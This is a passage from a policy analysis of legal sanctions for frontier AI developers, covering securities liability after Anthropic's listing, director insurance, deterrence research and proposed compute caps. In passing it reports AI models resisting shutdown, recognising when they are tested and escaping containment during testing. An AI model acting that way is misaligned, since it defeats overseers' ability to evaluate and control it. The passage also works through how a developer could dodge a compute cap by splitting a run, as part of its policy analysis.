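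Parliament later added an offense for disobeying certain Ofcom decisions on child safety. Even there, Ofcom must first identify the failure and tell the company what to do, so managers know what the law requires of them before they risk prosecution. This answers much of the fairness objection to the *Park* doctrine.

An early dispute showed how hard it is to enforce the law against managers abroad. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring its information requests, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. A company that ignores a request also doesn't name a manager, so the most precise part of the law, which applies to named managers, can't be used. Executives can be prosecuted under other provisions for offenses they consented to or allowed through neglect, but only if they come within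 reach of a British court.

The model would work better in the United States, where the leading developers' executives live. California says OpenAI answered a subpoena with blog posts and redacted messages. If a similar American law had applied, one named person would have had to show what they had done to get the company to answer in full.

### What Anthropic's stock listing adds

Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each on November 19, 2026, raising $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). Federal securities law now gives many investors a reason to check what the company says about safety.

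Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought shares issued under a registration statement, the document that describes the company to buyers, can sue if it contained a material falsehood or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading. They do not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them. Anthropic's liability is close to strict. The directors and the executives who signed can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and believed the statement was accurate. A director who had never asked the containment team about escapes would find that difficult to prove.

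If the document had falsely described a safeguard and the shares were worth $60 when investors sued, the investors could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion in total, minus any part of the fall in price that Anthropic could show had other causes. The maximum SB 53 fine for the same false statement would be $1 million. Anthropic could pay either amount, since it had about $131 billion on hand before the offering, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

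The threat of such suits makes companies candid about danger in general. About 94 pages of Anthropic's IPO filing cover risks (IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). The company warned that its models might resist shutdown, and conceded that they may recognize when it is testing them, which limits how well it can judge their safety (Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*). Investors who read this would find it hard to claim later that they were not warned. Courts have also held that a company misleads investors when it describes a risk as only possible after it has happened. Anthropic seems to have avoided that mistake, because its filing discusses models that escaped testing (Almazora 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*).

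Mowshowitz argues that the filing still plays down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating failures to control AI as ordinary engineering problems. He may be right, but tone is a poor basis for a lawsuit. Judges usually dismiss claims about vague assurances, such as a commitment to safety. Investors would need to identify a specific statement that was false or left out something important.

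If Anthropic later deceives investors intentionally or recklessly, in a quarterly report or perhaps even in a safety framework it publishes under SB 53, those investors can sue the company and the executives responsible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its finance chief must also start signing Sarbanes-Oxley certifications, which cover safety incidents only to the extent that they matter to investors.

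Outside auditors may not check the controls behind those signatures for years. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt newly listed companies for at least 60 months from having to hire an auditor to vouch for their financial controls, according to Maynard Nexsen's *SEC Proposes to Fundamentally Reshape the Rules Governing Public Company Reporting*. Management would still have to assess the controls every year (Dunshee, 2026).

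Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance investors' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its mission of developing AI responsibly, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Delaware law lets only shareholders, not the general public, sue to enforce this duty. In a listed company, they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, that is about 24,000 shares, which a nonprofit with a generous donor could buy.

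### Who ends up paying

Boeing's directors paid nothing toward the $237.5 million settlement, which is typical. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies paid damages or settlements with their own money.

Delaware companies can adopt exculpation clauses, which excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness. Since 2022 they can also excuse senior officers, but not in suits brought on the company's behalf. The clauses do not cover bad faith, so shareholders keep trying to prove it. A company can also indemnify executives who acted in good faith by paying their legal bills and often their settlements. It can reimburse a criminal fine if the executive had no reason to think his conduct was unlawful, so someone fined under the *Park* doctrine without knowing of the violation might get the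 money back.

Delaware does not let a company indemnify its directors for a settlement in a suit brought on the company's behalf, but the company can buy insurance that covers them. Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud only after a court has established it in a final ruling. Both sides therefore have a reason to settle before trial ends, because such a ruling could leave the shareholders with no insurer to collect from.

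Insurance might still make companies more careful if insurers charged careless ones more, but Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, who interviewed people across the industry for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), found that insurers did little to monitor the companies they covered. Anthropic told investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to IBTimes Australia. Without insurance, its directors could lose everything they own and still cover only a tiny fraction of the harm.

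Legislators can limit these protections. German law requires directors of stock corporations to bear at least 10 percent of any insured loss themselves, and any cap on their share must be at least one and a half times their fixed annual salary. The FDIC bars American banks from buying insurance that pays their managers' civil penalties. A frontier AI law could include either rule. Neither is needed for prison sentences, which executives must serve themselves.

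Besides the problem of money, it can be hard to establish who in a large company made a decision. For example, a researcher may design a test, a second team may approve the network settings and a vice president may set the deadline. Plaintiffs mostly respond by suing the company. The four nonprofits that sued five AI developers in November 2026 named no executives. Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman is an exception, but to win against Altman, the state will have to tie him to particular decisions or statements.

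Investigators who want to hold an individual responsible may settle for a junior employee. The only person prosecuted over the 737 MAX crashes was Mark Forkner, a technical pilot accused of misleading regulators about the plane's flight-control software. A jury acquitted him in 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be the engineer who configured the test environment but did not set the schedule or choose the model.

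Naming a senior executive for each duty in advance, as British banks must, deals with both problems. So does the *Park* test, because it places liability on the person with authority rather than on whoever made the last mistake. Protecting junior staff who report problems in writing would also help, since their messages are the best evidence of what their superiors knew. Companies may respond by writing less down. Coleman, King and Janvier (2026), in *Operational AI Washing*, call the board's records the main weapon of plaintiffs who accuse a company of misleading people about AI. But the door-plug case shows that full records can also help directors win, and a board with no safety records risks the kind of claim that Blue Bell's directors faced.

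Companies can also move their incorporation out of Delaware, and other states have been urging them to do so. Texas, where SpaceX reincorporated in 2024, lets listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3 percent of the stock before they sue on the company's behalf. In a company worth $1 trillion, 3 percent is $30 billion of shares.

### Evidence on deterrence

The evidence that punishing executives prevents corporate crime is weaker than supporters of the approach often suggest. *What Works?* (2016), a meta-analysis by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson, Melissa Rorie and Mariel Alper, found that punishment by itself had no consistent effect. Regular inspections that included some cooperation or education looked more promising, and a mixture of measures worked best. This does not show that personal liability is useless, because the studies covered many kinds of offense and researchers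 can rarely compare similar companies that differ only in what their executives risk. But it suggests that a regulator would be unwise to rely on prison terms without also inspecting companies.

Research on Sarbanes-Oxley is just as mixed. In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of nearly 950 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts. If investors had learned something from those oaths, share prices should have moved. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues found no such reaction, while Hsihui Chang and colleagues found that prices rose when companies certified. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that after the Act companies manipulated their accounting less but their real activities more, for example by cutting research spending to reach a profit target. An AI developer might likewise move work to a stage that its certified training total doesn't count.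 The provisions of Sarbanes-Oxley all took effect at about the same time, amid unusual public anger, so nobody can isolate the effect of certification.

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from coal and other mines. Since 2010, American mine owners that file reports with the SEC have had to include their safety violations in them, although these records were already public elsewhere. Hans Christensen and colleagues compared these companies' mines with those of other owners and found that safety citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, while labor productivity dropped by about 0.9 percent. The rule put safety records in front of investors and in documents that the chief executive has to sign, without threatening any executive with prison. Congress could require the same of listed AI developers, including a count of model escapes in every quarterly report.

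## Proposals to cap training compute and punish those who exceed the cap

No law in force limits how large a model a developer can train. A company that has met its reporting and testing duties can use ten or a hundred times as much compute for its next model. Several private groups want governments to set a maximum or require developers to get a license first. They mostly fear superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every intellectual task, because they believe nobody yet knows how to control it.

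In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, proposes worldwide caps on the compute used to train and run models. The advocacy group ControlAI wrote *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years, and *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for American lawmakers with specific thresholds. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group, released a complete draft law, which it announced in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that the United States and China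 would lead.

| Proposal | Limit | Enforcer | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Ban above 10^27 FLOP of training, or 10^20 operations per second when running | National regulators, later an international agency | Remote cutoff of chips, court-ordered halts, strict liability for harm, prison for executives in the worst cases |
| ControlAI | License to train above 10^25 FLOP; license for data centers above 10^17 operations per second | An independent US commission | Shutdown orders |
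| Center for AI Policy | Registration and monthly tests from 10^24 FLOP; permits for more dangerous models | A new federal agency | Up to 25 years in prison, strict liability, emergency seizure of model weights |
| MIRI | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval and monitoring above 10^22 | A coalition led by the United States and China | Trade sanctions, visa bans, disruption of forbidden projects |

ControlAI's brief specifies no fines or prison terms, but *A Narrow Path* would let national regulators permanently revoke licenses, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

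### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

At the rental price used earlier, a run at MIRI's limit costs about $3.1 million, which many startups could afford. Training two open models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took four to five times as much compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They also expect better algorithms to make models of that size considerably more capable by the time a treaty takes effect.

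Under the treaty, nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, and about five years to reach 10^24. A cheater would therefore have to link many small clusters or hide a large one. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips through sales records, power use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

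The treaty's sanctions mostly affect countries, so each member would still need national laws to punish its own developers. Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. They also list its drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead and some risk of helping authoritarian governments.

### Aguirre's caps, chip controls and liability

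Aguirre set his training cap of 10^27 FLOP above what any developer had used by March 2025. Renting the computing power for a run of that size would cost about $3.1 billion. His second cap limits a model's running speed to roughly the theoretical peak of 100,000 H100 chips. Existing laws that set compute thresholds don't limit running speed.

He explains the enforcement in a chapter called *How to not build AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches human experts across a broad range of tasks and can act on its own.) It relies on security features in the chips, similar to those that let people lock a stolen phone remotely. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, could use these features to:

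- find a chip by timing its replies, since one that answers within a thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 kilometers away;
- limit which other chips it can connect to;
- license a small amount of computing at a time, after which the chip stops until the governor renews its permission;
- certify which code, data and amount of compute produced a model.

The American government would first ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the cap. Within about a year, developers would have to register every run above 10^25 FLOP, and linked clusters of roughly 1,000 H100s or more would need regular permission from a governor. Later, an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would receive the same reports and could change the cap.

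The plan has separate rules on liability for harm. Those who create or host a system that is highly capable, general and autonomous would be liable without proof of fault, and victims could collect the full amount from any responsible company. Executives and directors would be personally liable only for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties for the most serious cases. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system lacks one of the three properties, is reliably safe, or uses at most a tenth of the compute allowed by the caps.

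### One training run in two data centers

Suppose a developer wants to use 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, 60 percent more than Aguirre's cap allows. It rents two data centers with 200,000 H100s each and does half the training in each, sending updates between them. It registers the halves as two unrelated models of 8 × 10^26 FLOP. At the useful speed assumed earlier, the job takes 116 days.

Splitting up a training run that exceeds the cap would not make it legal, because Aguirre's appendix, *Compute accounting technical details*, counts every computation that could have affected the finished model, wherever it took place. The total includes fine-tuning, preparing data, and training any larger model whose answers the new one learned from.

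The data centers would report accurate totals, but these would match the false registrations of two separate models, which a developer can lawfully train. Certificates from the chips would expose the split by showing that each half had taken in updates from the other, so the two halves had produced one model. But Aguirre would phase in certification last. In the first years developers would only file quarterly good-faith estimates, and the regulator would probably need an employee to reveal the split.

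Once the regulator knew, the governor could stop the run by refusing to renew the chips' permission. If the regulator had known from the start, the governor would have stopped the run after 72 days, when the combined total reached 10^27 FLOP. If the regulator found out on day 100, the developer would already have used about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP and would have the weights of a forbidden model. Running that model would also be illegal, since the cap covers all the compute behind a model's answers. If the chips were older and lacked the necessary features, the regulator would need a court order to stop the run.

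Limits on connections could help earlier by stopping chips in one center from linking directly to chips in the other. The developer might still pass updates through ordinary servers, but this would slow training.

If the model later caused $5 billion of damage, the developer would owe all of it, even if the developer had not been careless. If the developer had spent its money on the training run, the victims could seek damages from a cloud company that hosted the model. The executives who ordered the false registrations would have committed willful misconduct, so they could also owe damages and might go to prison. But if the model harmed nobody, nobody would owe damages, and Aguirre proposes no specific fine for exceeding the cap. A legislature that adopted his plan should add one, since a cap is meant to prevent harm.

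### Prison for training without permission

Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, breaking the rules would itself be punishable. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, a section-by-section reading of the bill, a developer using at least 10^24 FLOP would have to register its plans and test the model every month. If the model scored 80 percent on any one of certain benchmarks, the developer would have to stop training. To continue, it would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and the release. A panel of three randomly chosen officials would decide each application within 60 days.

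Training a model after a refusal, knowingly lying in an application or ignoring an emergency order would carry 10 to 25 years in prison. If the developer in the example described its two half-runs as separate models in its permit applications, its executives could face those prison terms even if the model never hurt anyone.

Training without applying would be only a misdemeanor, with six months to a year in prison. Mowshowitz, who supports most of the bill's core ideas, dislikes this lighter penalty because a developer that expects a refusal would do better not to apply. Making it the same offense as training after a refusal would solve the problem.

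The bill would also let the president declare an AI emergency for up to a year. The government could then suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or halt frontier AI work generally. Green-Lowe, the group's executive director, tells a critic in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that these powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the whole bill an unconstitutional prior restraint. Mowshowitz replies that somebody must be able to stop a dangerous project in a real emergency, and that nobody has suggested a better way.

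### Licensing and testing without a cap

Proposals this severe have not become law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest US state bills on frontier models won little support, while more moderate ones passed.

The licenses that Anderljung and his co-authors considered in 2023 are less drastic than a cap because they set no maximum size. A developer would need a license to release a frontier model and possibly another to train it. According to Lawfare, supporters of licensing worry that liability applies only after harm has happened. A license lets officials set conditions in advance, but it gives them less certainty than a cap because they have to judge each developer's precautions.

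Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. A developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over materials such as code and weights on request. Releasing a model without cooperating would be illegal and carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. At that minimum, a year of violations would cost $365 million, less than three days of OpenAI's revenue at its November 2026 pace of about $50 billion a year. Because the bill requires only cooperation, a developer could apparently still release a model that did badly in the tests.

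In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way to close that gap. Outside auditors would test frontier models for dangerous abilities, and the government could block the release of any model that failed, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic CEO Amodei proposes government authority to block risky AI models*. Civil penalties would depend on a company's revenue. If the rate matched the EU's maximum of 3 percent, a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion, equal to more than four years of fines at the Hawley-Blumenthal minimum.

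Blocking a model's release doesn't prevent accidents during training and testing, which is when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped in 2026. A cap or a training license applies earlier, but officials deciding on a training run have to rely on a forecast of what it will produce, since they don't yet have a finished model to examine as they would before a release.

### The case for severe sanctions

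No developer could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that cost trillions of dollars, and nobody could collect a fine after human extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, because governments take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely. If one forbidden training run could cause irreversible harm, the punishment has to be severe enough to deter anyone from starting it.

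A fixed cap also makes guilt easier to establish. Prosecutors would have to prove how much compute the company used and who knew about it, but they wouldn't have to persuade a jury that the model was dangerous. An executive who knew that a training run used 1.6 × 10^27 operations couldn't credibly claim to have thought it was under a cap of 10^27, even if they sincerely believed that the model was safe.

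Critics can reply that the jury should hear about the danger, because compute is only a rough proxy for it and the forbidden model might be harmless. They also doubt the probabilities. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most of the others presumably gave a lower figure. And if a small chance of extinction justifies every measure against it, it also justifies dangerous ones, such as sabotaging another country's data centers.

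A technology that more than a third of its own researchers consider this risky would normally face strict controls. Researchers' disagreement about the risk is still a reason to reserve long prison terms for people who lie to a regulator or defy an order, and to punish miscounting compute with a fine.

### Moving abroad

An executive who risks prison has more reason to relocate than one who risks a fine. Aguirre accepts that developers can generally get around a national ban by moving abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes a purely domestic ban on new data centers and recommends conditional international agreements,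 so that no country falls behind by acting first.

Supporters of caps reply that developers who move abroad would still depend on the same chip supply. TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and a remote lock on a chip works in any country. But these controls, like the export rules on rented chips, fail against a country that can make its own chips, so a lasting cap needs China's agreement.

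Local officials might not enforce a cap on training compute. During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. They changed only when Beijing sent inspectors who bypassed them. Officials in China or elsewhere might similarly protect an AI laboratory that brought their region jobs and prestige.

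### Hiding problems

Severe penalties can also discourage people from reporting mistakes. An engineer who reports that a training run has passed the cap might give prosecutors evidence against a manager or himself. The incident reporting bill H.R. 9477 avoids this by preventing a developer's reports from being used against the developer in court.

Supporters of severe sanctions can reasonably reply that the Center for AI Policy's bill protects whistleblowers and that Aguirre would not hold executives personally liable for ordinary mistakes. Strict liability also removes one reason for a company to avoid learning about problems, because it would owe the same damages whether or not it knew about them. A legislature could also promise not to prosecute anyone who promptly reported an overrun and stopped the training.

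Research that needs little compute is harder for these proposals to control. A cap makes efficient algorithms more valuable, and data center inspections can't detect the ideas behind them. A reader of *A Narrow Path* called this the plan's primary weakness. Scher and colleagues would ban some AI research outright and check compliance partly by interviewing researchers, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

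Aguirre would lower the cap as algorithms improve, but concedes that the cap may eventually stop being useful. He cites a study that found the compute needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models improved at that rate, after five years a training run of about 10^25 FLOP would match one that originally took 10^27.

### Incumbents and newcomers

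Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power. The Center for AI Policy's bill partly supports his argument, because officials would consider an applicant's resources and reputation, and a new company has less of both. Amodei's proposal raises the same concern, since Anthropic can afford outside tests more easily than a startup can.

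The objection is weak against a high cap. Very few companies can pay for a $3.1 billion training run, so Aguirre's limit would hold back the leaders while smaller competitors caught up.

This objection is much stronger against MIRI's treaty. Companies could keep using existing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, but no newcomer could train a model that large. Today's leaders would have a legally protected advantage for as long as the treaty lasted, possibly decades. Supporters would probably accept this as necessary for survival. Governments could reduce this advantage by requiring the owners of those models to offer them to competitors on fair terms.

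### Control of computing by the state

A government that can switch off any large cluster can use that power against its critics as well as against dangerous models. Aguirre admits that at the national level his plan looks much like nationalizing computation. He considers it safer than a merger between the government and the leading AI companies, and notes that the governor could work from usage data without seeing anyone's models or training data.

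Supporters can also point out that the United States already restricts models without a clear law. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that Trump has in effect created a licensing regime in near-total secrecy. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter article on the June 2026 order against Anthropic, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. A statute could at least state the grounds for a refusal and let the developer appeal.

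That is a good argument for replacing informal pressure with law, but a weaker one for chip controls, which would outlast the officials who introduced them and could work without anyone's cooperation. Aguirre mentions that chips could require signed permission from several governors instead of one, which would be a useful safeguard. If a chip needed approval from any three of five independent bodies, no single official could shut down a company or let a favored one exceed the cap.
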